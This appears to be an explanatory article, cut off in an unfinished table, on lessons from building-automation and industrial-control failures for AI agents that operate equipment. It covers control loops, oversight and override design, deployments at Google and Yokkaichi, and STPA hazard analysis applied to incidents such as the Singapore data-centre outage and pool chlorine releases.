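# Lessons from building automation and industrial control failures for AI agents that operate equipment

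## How automated equipment is controlled and where an AI agent connects

Automatic control means keeping a physical quantity, such as a temperature, a water level or a speed, near a chosen value without a person making each adjustment. It runs the heating in most homes, the ventilation and door locks in large buildings, and the pumps and valves of factories, waterworks and refineries. Engineers call the computers and networks that do this work operational technology, to distinguish them from office computing, because they operate physical equipment such as valves, locks and burners. A failure can burn, crush or poison someone, or shut people out of their own building. Official investigators have documented such failures for decades.

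Their findings now also matter to people who connect AI agents to equipment. An agent here is an AI system that chooses commands for equipment by itself, whether it runs on a language model or on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The equipment is usually older than the agent. The 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from NIST, the US standards institute, puts the working life of operational technology at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for ordinary IT. So an agent mostly joins a control system that other people designed, with its own limits and manual switches, and that system strongly affects how much harm the agent's mistakes can do.

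### One loop, step by step

A thermostat and a gas furnace are enough to show the principle. The US Department of Energy's *Process Controls*, a training handbook for nuclear facilities, divides automatic control into four functions: measurement, comparison, computation and correction. Control Guru's *Components of a Control Loop*, an engineering tutorial, traces them through a home heating system. Take a room at 19.5 °C and a setpoint, the target value, of 21 °C:

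1. A sensor, in a modern thermostat a resistor whose resistance changes with temperature, measures 19.5 °C and sends the reading to the controller.
2. The controller subtracts the reading from the setpoint. The error is 21 − 19.5 = 1.5 degrees.
3. A positive error means the room is too cold, so the controller sends the command "open" to the fuel valve.
4. The valve's actuator, the device that turns a command into physical action, is a solenoid. Current in a coil creates a magnetic field, which pulls the valve open against a spring. Gas flows and the furnace heats the house.
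5. The room warms and the sensor measures again. Once the reading passes 21 °C the error turns negative, and the controller closes the valve.

Engineers call this a closed loop, because the result of each command comes back as the next measurement. The controller needs no information about why the room cooled, since an open window, a cold night and a missing roof tile all produce the same positive error. An open loop lacks this feedback. In the Department of Energy's example, a pump feeds chemicals into water at a speed an operator has chosen. If the water's chemistry changes, the pump keeps running at the same speed until the operator intervenes.

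Strictly, the loop regulates the measurement rather than the quantity being measured. Control Guru illustrates this with a car's cruise control, which, in the version it describes, counts how often a magnet on the transmission shaft passes a detector and adjusts the throttle to hold that rate steady. The rate is usually a good proxy for road speed. But a loop with a bad sensor will hold the bad reading at the setpoint and leave the actual quantity uncontrolled.

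Switching a valve fully open or fully shut is crude, and most industrial loops can command anything in between. The commonest method adds three terms:

command = (K₁ × present error) + (K₂ × accumulated past error) + (K₃ × rate at which the error is changing)

An engineer tunes the three constants to the equipment. With the first term alone, the loop tends to settle near the setpoint without reaching it. *Automatic and DDC Control Fundamentals and Energy Conservation for HVAC Equipment*, course material from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, gives an example where the gap is about 4 °F (2 °C). The second term closes the gap by growing for as long as it remains. The third reacts to fast changes before the error becomes large. A cheap controller repeats this ordinary arithmetic reliably for years, so replacing it with an agent needs a fairly strong justification.

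### From one heater to a building and a plant

A building management system is a network of such controllers. It can cover heating, ventilation, lighting, electrical supply, fire systems and access. Engineered Systems, a trade magazine, says that even a moderately sized system often has thousands of loops, with three or more in the controller of a single air-supply box, which regulates airflow to one zone. Each loop connects to the building through a small set of signals. Inputs either have two states (smoke alarm on or off) or vary over a range (duct temperature), and so do outputs (start a fan, or set a damper to 40% open). An agent affects the building through outputs like these, however elaborate its reasoning, and someone can list them.

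Door controls use the same network but don't regulate a quantity such as temperature. A reader sends badge data to a door controller, an access server approves or refuses entry, and the controller unlocks the door or leaves it locked. NIST notes that the server may be in the building or in the cloud. If it is in the cloud, opening the door can depend on an internet connection.

Control loops can also be layered, with the output of a slow loop serving as the setpoint of a faster one below it. For example, a calculation based on outdoor temperature can set the target for the boiler water, while a separate controller holds the water at that temperature. In the 1980s, the National Bureau of Standards, NIST's predecessor, described software that does this as "reset", which means changing the setpoint of a feedback controller so that the system's output matches the load. Software above the loop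 has been changing setpoints for some forty years, and an agent can take over that job through the same connection.

Not every building has that connection. NIST's 2026 project page *AI-Optimized Building Controls* reports that 60% of US commercial buildings over 4,600 m² have a building automation system (its term for a building management system), compared with 13% of smaller ones. NIST lists the absence of these systems among the obstacles to AI control of heating and cooling, along with cost and a lack of trust.

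A factory or refinery uses the same loop with sturdier parts. The local controller is typically a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that runs one machine or process. A supervisory computer collects readings from the PLCs and sends them new setpoints, and operators watch and adjust the process on a screen. When equipment is spread over long distances, as in pipelines and water networks, the supervisory computer polls it at intervals, and NIST gives 5 or 60 seconds as examples. The PLC keeps control of the local process between polls. Small installations may have only a PLC, with no central server or operator screen and very little human involvement.

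Hazardous processes often also have a safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and actuators. Its only purpose is to bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold. Suppose a PLC holds a reactor at 150 °C. If the PLC's sensor fails and the heater stays on, the safety system cuts the heat when its own sensor reads, for example, 180 °C. This protection depends on the two systems being separate, and designers historically kept safety systems physically apart from the control network, with no data link between them. NIST reports that some modern products combine the two so that safety data can reach the control system. This is convenient, but anyone adding an agent can no longer assume that it has no path to the safety logic.

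### The layers, from valve to office

Engineers usually draw these parts as a stack called the Purdue model. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partner agencies in six other countries, places current and possible uses of AI on it:

| Layer | What sits there | In an office building | AI uses that CISA lists |
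|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Field devices | Sensors and actuators | Thermistor, radiator valve, door lock | Supplying data to train models |
| 1. Local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | Room or boiler controller | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2. Local supervision | Operator screens and supervisory software for one process | Screen for the heating plant | Early warning of equipment faults |
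| 3. Site-wide supervision | Stored process data, production management | Years of temperature and energy records | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators |
| 4–5. Business networks | Corporate computers | Email, accounts, room bookings | Language models and agents for business workflow, analysis of exported data |

CISA observes that predictive models typically work in layers 0 to 3 and language models in layers 4 and 5, sometimes on data that has left the control network. A language-model agent that operates a valve therefore acts across these layers and crosses the boundary between the corporate and control networks. NIST advises protecting that boundary with firewalls or one-way gateways, and using separate logins on each side.

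### Three places to attach an agent

**Advising a person.** The agent reads data and recommends an action, and a person decides whether to take it. In the heated room, it might suggest lowering the setpoint to 18 °C overnight. CISA's worked example is a maintenance system with read-only access to plant data. CISA suggests feeding recommendations from such passive systems into the site's existing procedure for approving changes. Much of the work on language models in control engineering is also advisory. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys uses such as drafting simulation code and helping engineers design controllers, and describes the models as extending human capability, not replacing it. Advising also has a security advantage, because the control network can push data out to the agent without granting it a standing connection inward,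 which is the arrangement CISA prefers.

An agent that changes setpoints writes a target such as 18 °C, and the existing controller regulates the equipment to meet it. The agent needs a path into the control network, so a one-way data flow out of it is no longer enough. Control loops repeat on cycles from milliseconds to minutes, but an agent that takes ten seconds to answer does no damage if the controller keeps regulating in the meantime. If the agent crashes, the loop will normally hold the last setpoint, even if the agent had set it to 35 °C by mistake.

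An agent that commands actuators directly, for example by sending "open" and "close" to a fuel valve, takes the controller's place and must measure, compare and correct on time in every cycle. If it stalls just after sending "open", gas keeps flowing until some other device closes the valve. CISA warns that AI systems may miss the strict timing that control requires, and that problems under active AI control can escalate before operators notice them. It advises limiting such control without a human in the loop, and says that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings.

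NIST says that human oversight is essential in most safety-critical operations, but also that some processes run too fast or too regularly for people to control reliably, which is why automatic controllers exist. A person can approve a new overnight temperature but not individual valve movements several times a second, so human control over those movements has to mean deciding beforehand what the agent may do.

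An agent that edits a controller's program belongs in the same category as agents that command equipment directly, even if it never sends a command itself, because its edits change every command that follows and remain after it disconnects. Many PLCs have a physical key switch for this reason, and NIST recommends leaving the key in the "Run" position except during programming.

An agent's access determines which of these groups it belongs to. An "advisory" agent whose login can write setpoints is a setpoint-changing agent, even if it has been instructed not to change them. AI already helps operate some buildings, and a good first step in reviewing such an installation is to check which values the agent's account can write.

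### Interlocks, overrides, emergency stops and fail states

Interlock is one of four terms that recur in almost every accident report. An interlock is a rule, built into wiring or separate logic, that blocks an action unless a safe condition holds. The home furnace in Control Guru's example needs one to make sure the burner switches on and off with the fuel valve.

An override is a human command that replaces the automatic one until someone releases it. The control panels in the Department of Energy's handbook have a switch for changing from "auto" to "manual" and, beside it, a knob for setting the output by hand. On a shared network, whether an override holds against an agent depends on how the system ranks competing commands.

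An emergency stop halts hazardous motion or flow at once, without going through normal control. The international machinery standard (ISO, 2006) defines it as a function that a single human action can start. Stopping is not always safe, and the later edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), exempts machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

A fail state is the position an actuator takes when its power, signal or controller fails. An air-driven valve has a spring that moves it to a predetermined position, either fully open or fully closed, when it loses air. The right position depends on what the valve does. A fuel valve should normally fail closed, while a cooling-water valve often should fail open.

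### Where the incident evidence comes from

Most of what outsiders can learn about these devices in service comes from accident investigations, and few other sources describe control failures in as much detail. Investigations usually follow a death, an injury or the loss of valuable property. Investigators reconstruct the sequence of events from logs, damaged parts and interviews, often minute by minute. A good report can establish which valve moved, what the screen showed and why the manual control did not work.

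The same process leaves out nearly all the successes. When an operator notices a wrong temperature, switches to manual and closes a valve, nobody opens an inquiry. There may be no record of the event either, because many operational systems may lack error logging, according to NIST. Ten reports of failed overrides might come from twenty attempts or from two million. Published accidents are therefore much better evidence of how control systems fail than of how often they fail. We cannot use a count of them to show that one design is safer than another unless we also know how many of each design are in use and for how long.

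Most of the accidents on record involved conventional controllers and human operators, so they don't show how often an AI agent will send a bad command. Reports of a jammed valve or a dead manual switch still apply directly, because the agent will depend on the same hardware. Better records could narrow this gap in the evidence. CISA advises logging the agent's decisions under an identity separate from those of human users and other machines, which is easy to do and lets an investigator later tell who or what moved the valve.

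## Choosing how much control to give the agent

An agent can advise a person, change setpoints within limits, or command actuators directly. Giving it more control usually brings more of the benefit, because nobody has to carry out its decisions by hand, but it also leaves people less time to stop a bad decision.

| Agent's role | Main benefit | How fast a bad decision does harm | When a person can intervene |
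|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Staff learn from the agent's analysis | Not until someone follows the advice | Before every action |
| Setpoints within limits | Continuous adjustment without an operator's labour | Usually minutes to hours, as the process drifts towards the wrong target | After the change, if someone notices the drift |
| Direct actuation | Can run processes that ordinary controllers handle badly | Sometimes within a second | Often too late for any single command |

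The equipment matters as much as the role. A person can prevent harm only if they can notice a bad command, decide what to do and act before the harm occurs. If an agent sets a 21 °C room to 35 °C and the room warms by 3 degrees an hour, it will take more than four hours to reach that temperature, and the occupants will complain long before then. If a tank's level is 50 cm below the brim and rising by 10 cm a minute, the operator has five minutes. A press closing on someone's hand leaves no time to intervene. Unsupervised setpoint changes can therefore be acceptable in an office but reckless in a chemical plant, and a promise of "human oversight" gives little assurance until someone has estimated these times.

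### Google's data centres

The best-known move from advice to control took place in Google's data centres. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to operators. Google reported that year that machine learning had cut cooling energy by up to 40%, a figure that Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls the industry's best-known benchmark. The operators learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and that the operators asked whether they could get similar savings without making the changes by hand.

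The version that DeepMind announced in 2018 removed the manual step. Every five minutes it sent readings from thousands of sensors to neural networks in the cloud, which predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The software then picked the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfied its safety constraints, and the data centre's local control system checked the choice and carried it out. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards:

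- The software estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards the doubtful ones.
- Two layers check every chosen action: the cloud software against a list of constraints from the operators, and the local control system against its own.
- A monitor looks continuously for violations of the safety constraints.
- After a violation, the system switches automatically to a neutral state.
- The switch is smooth, so that the equipment does not change suddenly.
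- The cloud software and the plant stay in constant communication.
- Conventional control rules stand ready to run the cooling without the AI.
- An operator's override always beats the AI's commands.

Only the confidence estimate and the double check stop a bad action before it happens. Most of the other safeguards detect trouble or return the plant to ordinary control, so the designers evidently expected the AI to be wrong sometimes.

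DeepMind called this direct control, meaning that decisions reached the equipment without going through a person. But a five-minute cycle is far too slow to regulate a valve, so the site's ordinary controllers presumably kept doing that. The arrangement looks closer to changing setpoints within limits than to direct actuation.

The energy used per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level when autonomous control began and about 30% below after nine months. DeepMind had confined the system to a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings in return. The 30% is an average and the earlier 40% is a maximum, so the difference does not show that advice worked better than autonomous control. Both are also measured against past performance, so other changes at the sites may account for part of the saving.

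In a later test with a stronger comparison, DeepMind and Google tried the approach at two outside facilities with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems (Mankowitz, 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies them as a university's chiller plant and a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. In live A/B tests against Trane's rule-based controllers, the agent saved 9% at the university and 13% at the mixed-use building, and it kept conditions comfortable about as reliably as those controllers did. These smaller savings are probably a better guide than the earlier figure for the owner of an ordinary building that already has competent controls, though they don't discredit that figure, because the sites differ from Google's. The survey doesn't count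 Google's own cooling system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may instead use predictive control (forecasting the results of possible actions and choosing the best), so a vendor of reinforcement-learning products can't simply cite Google's savings as evidence for them.

Only part of what has happened to the Google system is public. The Star's *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners* (2022) reported that DeepMind's algorithms were still adjusting Google's data centres and that Google had begun to offer a similar service to its cloud customers. Google reports an average power usage effectiveness of 1.09 for 2025, meaning that cooling, power distribution and other overheads used 9 units of energy for every 100 that went into computing. That is very efficient, but the figure also reflects building design and hardware, so it doesn't show how much the AI contributed. Uptime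 Institute cautions that published savings from AI cooling may be a poor guide to what another operator would achieve.

Jim Gao, who co-wrote the 2018 account and helped take AI from advice to control at Google, now sells language models mainly for advice and other kinds of AI for control. He runs Phaidra, a company founded in 2019 that sells AI control for data centres and industrial plants. *Semantic Blindness* (Singh and Levstik, 2026), a conference talk from the company, presents a language-model assistant that helps staff find and troubleshoot problems, while separate, specialised agents monitor and optimise the infrastructure. Phaidra also advertises fully autonomous control of cooling at the drug maker Merck's largest manufacturing site.

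### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

In Japan, the control-system maker Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let their agent directly control two valves on a distillation column at JSR's Yokkaichi plant, now owned by ENEOS Materials. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Conventional controllers could not hold the liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat, partly because the weather disturbed the process, so operators had been setting the valves by hand.

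Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes how the companies handed over control in stages, starting in August 2020. The agent first trained on a simulator of the plant, using reinforcement learning. Next, operators typed its proposed valve settings into the control system, so a person saw each command before the plant received it. The agent set the valves directly only after this stage. Yokogawa (2022) announced that the agent had done so for 35 consecutive days (840 hours), ending on 21 February 2022.

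During those weeks, one of the plant's staff received several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI. It was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The plant had separate safety instrumentation, and the team could switch the AI off and return to ordinary control at any time, but some operators apparently felt they needed permission. On a faster process, stopping the AI might no longer help by the time the call ended.

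Yokogawa (2023) announced the agent's formal adoption after almost a year of operation, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. The agent used 40% less steam than manual control had, and operators no longer had to enter valve settings. It keeps the liquid level within 5% of its target, and the staff would like it to stay within 2%. Yokogawa also says that the same model could stay in use after modifications to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. In its other account, Yokogawa says that a new, more stable version started work after the shutdown in early 2022. The two statements may concern different shutdowns, but a buyer should ask how much retraining a change to the plant requires.

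By October 2025 the method was in use at a larger and more hazardous site, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where Yokogawa (2025) reported that several coordinated agents were controlling the removal of acid gas. The companies again trained the agents on a simulator and extended their control in three phases. They also connected the agents to the existing control system to keep its safety functions. *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, 2025) reported early reductions of 10–15% in the use of steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gas) and about 5% in electricity use, with far fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

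These are suppliers' and customers' accounts of successful projects, and none gives the number of bad commands or forced shutdowns. They do show that a specialised agent can run real valves for long periods. Yokogawa doesn't extend that claim to language models. Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a solutions architect at the company, says in Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* that users can get recommendations from generative AI, "though not yet for closed-loop control".

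### The record of language models

The Yokkaichi agent learned to do one job at one plant. A language model comes with broad knowledge and needs no such training, which makes it attractive for equipment that nobody has the money or data to simulate. The evidence that it can control such equipment is much thinner. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. They sorted the models' roles into four levels of responsibility:

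1. The model recommends, and a person decides and acts.
2. The model produces something such as code or a report, and a person reviews it before use.
3. The model issues commands without prior approval where the stakes are low, for example to change a comfort setpoint.
4. The model issues commands that affect safety, such as an emergency boiler shutdown, without human approval.

None of the 66 studies gave a model the fourth level of responsibility, and only four gave one the third. Neubauer and colleagues interpret this as restraint by researchers. The counts don't show that models failed at safety-critical control, and they leave open how well models would do.

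The reviewers judged 63 studies fit only for research, three nearly ready for industry to adopt, and none ready now. Of the 15 studies that dealt mainly with control, 12 tested their systems only in simulation. One paper presents its work as a field study of a hospital's chillers and reports 1.9% better energy savings than an expert's policy, but its methods section describes a simulation calibrated to the plant.

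The main exception is a trial in a working office, where a model chose temperature setpoints using heat maps of the room, occupants' comments and sensor readings. It ran for about seven and a half weeks in two periods, with people still in the loop, and reportedly cut energy use by 47.9%. The result is encouraging, but a trial of less than two months in one office can't show how the model handles a full year of weather or a failed sensor.

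Two technical problems recur in the review. Language models take seconds or longer per decision. That is fast enough for deciding every few minutes how many chillers to run, but too slow for control loops that need an answer in under a second. They can also give different recommendations when someone repeats the same run, so one good result is weak evidence that the next will be good. The reviewers found no formal layer of constraints between the model and the equipment in the control prototypes.

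Some of these findings will soon be out of date. The review covers papers indexed by the end of March 2026, excluding preprints and vendors' demonstrations, and its most common models are GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old. A newer model may well reason better about a chiller, but it still needs to be tested on a real one. Neubauer and colleagues make giving models more responsibility conditional on field testing, not on capability alone.

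*Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026) used a more recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on a much longer task. Its agents managed a simulated wheat field for a 241-day season. At each step, they chose whether to irrigate, apply one of three fertilisers or do nothing. Fixed software summarised the weather, soil and crop readings. One instance of the model combined the summaries, another chose an action, and a third reviewed the amount. A fixed program then rejected invalid commands, and a fourth instance assessed the results and passed its comments back to the others. The season took 964 calls to the model, an average of four a day.

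The comparison was with a reinforcement-learning agent trained on one location, soil and year of weather. The researchers tested both agents there and then changed all three conditions:

| Conditions | Agent | Yield (kg/ha) | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Irrigation (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | Language model | 4,152 | 68 | 21 |
| Same as in training | Reinforcement learning | 5,976 | 554 | 141 |
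| Changed | Language model | 6,519 | 98 | 28.5 |
| Changed | Reinforcement learning | 110 | 632 | 113 |

In familiar conditions, the language model produced about 69% of the trained agent's yield with far less water and fertiliser. In the changed conditions, the trained agent kept applying large amounts of water and fertiliser but grew almost nothing. An agent trained at one site can evidently fail badly at another.

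The contrast probably exaggerates the weakness of reinforcement learning. The researchers trained their agent for under three hours on a single computer, and more varied training might have helped. The Yokkaichi agent, after all, coped with a full year of real weather. Kaushik and colleagues also report one result per condition, with no spread across repeated runs, and they tested only in a simulator. Oddly, their reviewing step could raise or lower an amount but could not cancel the action. The study is decent evidence that a language model can pursue a slow physical task for months without retraining. It measured yield and resource use, so it provides little evidence of how often such an agent would do something dangerous.

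### What nine agencies advise

Both papers appeared after the joint guidance that CISA and eight other agencies from seven countries issued in December 2025, and neither gives much reason to relax it. The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, because AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and language models can produce plausible falsehoods. This leaves room for language models in some control work, since lowering an office to 19 °C overnight isn't normally a safety decision, while deciding whether to cut the heat to an overheating reactor clearly is.

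For control in general, the agencies want limits on what AI does without a human in the loop, but they don't define those limits. They are firmer that every process using AI should be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control. They also say operators should set the performance and safety thresholds for reverting in advance, and document how staff can bypass or replace the AI. The guidance is voluntary, so purchasers who want these provisions have to put them in the contract. The agencies suggest that contracts also specify when AI features can be disabled and leave that control with the operator.

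Before deciding how much control to give an agent, operators can ask whether an established technology would do the job. At Yokkaichi the answer was no, because conventional control had already failed on those two valves. In many buildings, a properly tuned thermostat schedule may be enough.

The deployments at Google and Yokkaichi only partly follow this advice. Both could return to ordinary control at any time, but neither had a person approving each action, and removing that step was much of their purpose.

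### The case for more autonomy

Human approval stops being a real check when operators have more proposals than they can review carefully. A system that proposes new settings every five minutes makes 288 proposals a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take more than nine and a half hours. Few people could do that attentively for a week. An operator who clicks "approve" without reading provides no more protection than full automation, even though each approval is recorded as a human decision.

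Manual control has risks too. The Yokkaichi operators had a heavy workload and often had to intervene when something disturbed the column. They point out that, unlike the agent, a person cannot operate both valves at once. Yokogawa says the change reduced mental stress and opportunities for human error. Yokogawa sells the agent, but its claim is believable because machines are good at dull, fiddly tasks that need steady attention. But the operators also lose practice that they will need if the agent fails.

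When a process is slow, a person can often approve a whole plan instead of each step. Control Global describes a brewery in Kyoto Prefecture where Yokogawa's algorithm calculated a temperature schedule for fermenting a beer. The brewmaster reviewed the schedule, set the temperatures by hand and tasted the beer along the way. Fermentation took 240 hours instead of 336, and the beer met all its quality criteria. Connecting the algorithm to the tank would have saved the brewmaster a little work, but it probably would have had few other benefits.

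Current evidence supports letting a language-model agent give advice, and letting it change setpoints within limits where harm develops slowly and an ordinary controller does the regulating. The only agents with a real record of controlling equipment directly are specialised ones that first trained on a simulator of the plant and worked alongside its existing safety functions. Even for those agents, 35 days without an incident is little evidence about a fault that occurs once in ten years.

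Anyone who wants to go further can copy the middle stage at Yokkaichi, in which operators entered the agent's proposals by hand, and record which proposals the operators refuse and why. If they still refuse one in twenty, the agent isn't ready to act alone. It is also worth checking that operators are still reading the proposals if they never refuse any.

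## Listing the commands that could cause harm

Before an agent gets write access to equipment, someone should work out which of its commands could hurt people or damage property, and in what circumstances. Many accidents involve no broken part, but engineers asked what might go wrong tend to list broken parts, such as a stuck valve or a dead sensor. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when car ferries in Washington State came to a standstill because rental cars could not drive off them. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that worked as intended, disabling any car that moved with its engine off, as every car on a ferry does.

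The handbook teaches System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that starts from commands instead of broken parts. The method suits an agent well because an agent can affect the equipment only through its commands, and its account permissions show which ones it can send.

### The four steps

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** A loss is anything the people concerned find unacceptable, such as an injury, a flooded floor or a theft. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in worst-case conditions. "Toxic gas in the pool" is a hazard. "Faulty flow switch" is only one possible cause of it, and naming causes this early makes others easy to miss. Leveson and Thomas suggest a maximum of seven to ten hazards.
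2. **Draw the control structure.** The drawing shows who or what sends each command and what information comes back. Sometimes this alone exposes a flaw, such as two controllers that can send conflicting commands to one damper.
3. **Examine each command.** For every command in the drawing, the analyst asks when it would create a hazard.
4. **Look for reasons.** The analyst works out why a controller might send a harmful command, and also how equipment might fail to carry out a safe one. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, keeps the four steps but gives this last one a more formal structure, partly to help beginners who get stuck.

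The third step consists of four questions. Does harm follow if the controller:

- gives the command (including too much of it, too little, or in the wrong direction)?
- does not give it?
- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order?
- stops it too soon or holds it too long?

Leveson and Thomas call these four categories "provably complete". A controller either sends a command or doesn't, and a command it sends can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. The list of harmful commands can still be incomplete, because an analyst who doesn't think of a cleaner working at 3 a.m. will miss that case in all four categories.

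Each entry on the list has five parts, which are the source, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. An example is "The agent (source) gives (type) the 'close damper' command (command) while the boiler is burning gas (context), so combustion gases can collect indoors (hazard)." The context is essential because closing a damper is usually harmless, and nobody would install a command that was always dangerous. The context must also describe the actual state of the building, as in "The agent turns off the ventilation while people are in the office." Writing "when its data show an empty office" instead would mix in a possible cause, false data, which belongs in step four.

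Reversing an entry produces a constraint, such as "the damper must not close while the boiler is burning gas." An entry stays on the list even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not work when it is needed.

Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA has found every cause the older methods found, plus many others, at lower cost. They are promoting their own method, so some caution is reasonable. STPA doesn't estimate how likely a harmful command is, so users have to rank the commands by the losses they could cause.

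### Four incidents, one for each type

No AI agent was involved in any of these incidents, but an agent with the same access could have sent the same commands.

On 14 October 2023, during a planned upgrade at an Equinix data centre in Singapore, a contractor sent an incorrect signal to close the valves from the chilled-water buffer tanks, according to Equinix's account as reported by TechSpot. The building overheated, and the computer systems of two banks, DBS and Citibank, shut down. According to a minister's answer in Mondo Visione's *Oral Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On Banking Services Disruption* (2023), about 2.5 million payment and cash-machine transactions were not completed. Up to 810,000 attempts to reach the banks' online services failed before 4:47 the next morning.

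Closing those valves is presumably routine when staff isolate the tanks for maintenance, but here it did harm because running servers needed the water. A suitable constraint would be that the valves must not close while servers are running unless another source is supplying enough chilled water. Both banks also had backup data centres, but a network misconfiguration prevented a full recovery at DBS's site, and connectivity problems prevented one at Citibank's. Annual exercises had not revealed either problem, which is a good reason to keep a command on the list even when a backup exists.

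On 29 September 2017, workers maintaining the fire-suppression system at a Microsoft data centre in the Azure North Europe region accidentally released its gas. The air handlers then stopped automatically, without anyone giving a command. Microsoft's incident report, quoted by Data Center Knowledge, said this was "as designed for containment and safety". Stopping them makes sense in a fire, when moving air could carry the gas away, but there was no fire and the servers kept producing heat. The temperature rose until some systems shut themselves down, causing an outage of nearly seven hours, according to the trade publication DCD. GeekWire reported that some machines did not shut down in a controlled way.

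An analyst who looked only at the commands sent would find the order to stop the air handlers, which was correct. The harm occurred because no second command followed, either to restart the cooling once staff had ruled out a fire or to shut the servers down in an orderly way before they overheated.

A command that is useful in an emergency can cause harm at other times. The control panel at a Miami jail had a "group release" option that opened all the cell doors in a wing at once, which could save lives in a fire. On 13 June 2013, 48 doors in a maximum-security wing opened when there was no emergency. AP's *Security breach investigated at Miami-Dade jail* reports that they were open for less than five minutes. In that time, four inmates attacked a fifth, who injured his ankle and back when he jumped from the second-floor tier to escape.

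The doors had also opened on 20 May. TechWell's *Computer Glitch Blamed for Opening Prison Cell Doors* (2013) reports that the jail then added a confirmation step to prevent accidental releases, but the doors opened again. The county blamed operator error, according to CBS News. However, "operator error" was the only kind of event the software recorded, and officials did not know what triggered the operator error message. Zetter, in *Prison computer ‘glitch’ blamed for opening cell doors in maximum-security wing*, raised the possibility that a staff member or a remote intruder had opened the doors deliberately.

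A confirmation step protects only against a careless press, but a constraint should protect against other causes too. For example, the doors could open together only when a fire alarm is active or two officers turn keys at separate stations. If the lock circuit itself enforced that rule, it would also protect against a software fault.

**A command can cause harm if it stays in effect too long.** In a swimming pool's plumbing, one feeder adds chlorine solution to the circulating water and another adds acid further along, so that the water dilutes both before they meet. According to CDC, the US public health agency, if the water stops flowing while the feeders keep running, the concentrated chemicals mix in the pipe and produce toxic chlorine gas.

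This happened at a water park in Contra Costa County, California, in June 2015. Wilken, DiMaggio and colleagues found in *Inhalational Chlorine Injuries at Public Aquatic Venues* that the controller had recorded no flow for about 16 hours, while the feeders ran on and off and added roughly 81 gallons (307 litres) of chlorine solution and 2 gallons (8 litres) of acid. An interlock should have stopped the feeders but failed for unknown reasons, and in the morning staff turned off an alarm. When staff restarted the pump at about 2:20 p.m., it pushed the gas into a pool with around 50 people in it, and 34 fell ill.

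The restart was also a command in the wrong order, because the bathers should have left first. Wilken and colleagues reviewed nine such releases in California between 2008 and 2015, and in seven of them staff had restarted the pump with people in the water. A constraint against restarting the pump with people present has to cover the whole pool area, not just the water. *Pool Chemical Injuries in Public and Residential Settings*, by Vanden Esschert, Haileyesus and colleagues, describes a 2018 case at a New York pool where lifeguards cleared the water before an operator restarted the pump. More gas came out, and people in the surrounding area reported blisters, nausea and vomiting.

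CDC's *2024 MAHC Code* (2024), a model code that binds pools only where a state or local authority adopts it, requires an interlock that disables the feeders when flow is low or absent. The interlock must use at least two of three sources: the pump's power, a flow or pressure device in the return line, and a flow device at the chemical controller. A second source matters because sensors can fail, and a faulty flow-switch monitor caused one of the California cases. CDC's *The 2024 Model Aquatic Health Code* (2024) lists a missing, faulty or bypassed interlock among the new grounds for closing a pool immediately.

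Winnebago County in Wisconsin publishes instructions for testing this constraint. With the feeders running, the operator shuts off the water to the flow sensor and checks that the disinfectant feeder stops. If it keeps feeding, the interlock has failed and needs repair, even if the cause is unknown.

Some of these incidents would also fit under another heading. The Azure shutdown, for instance, could be listed as a "stop" command that is harmful when given. The choice of heading doesn't matter much. Leveson and Thomas use an aircraft's brakes to show that an analyst finds the same dangers whether they treat braking as one continuous command or as separate start and stop commands. The analyst's time is better spent on the context than on arguing about the heading.

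### An office worked through

Suppose an agent runs three systems in a small office:

- Ventilation: a supply fan, an extract fan and a damper that admits outdoor air.
- Heating: a gas boiler, which the agent can switch on and off, and the setpoint for its water. The boiler is an older type that takes its air from the building and relies on warm gases rising up a flue.
- Doors: electric locks on the street door, the stairs and the exits.

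The losses to prevent are injury, damage to the building and theft. Four hazards could lead to them: bad air (smoke, fumes, combustion gases or too little fresh air), water that overheats or freezes in the heating system, people being trapped inside, and strangers being able to get in.

The agent has six kinds of command, one for each of the two fans and one each for the damper, the boiler, the setpoint and the locks. Asking four questions about each gives 24 boxes, though some stay empty and others hold several entries. The table gives ten entries. The numbers in it are only examples, and the right ones depend on the building, the equipment and local rules.

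| Harmful command | Type | Hazard | Constraint | Test |
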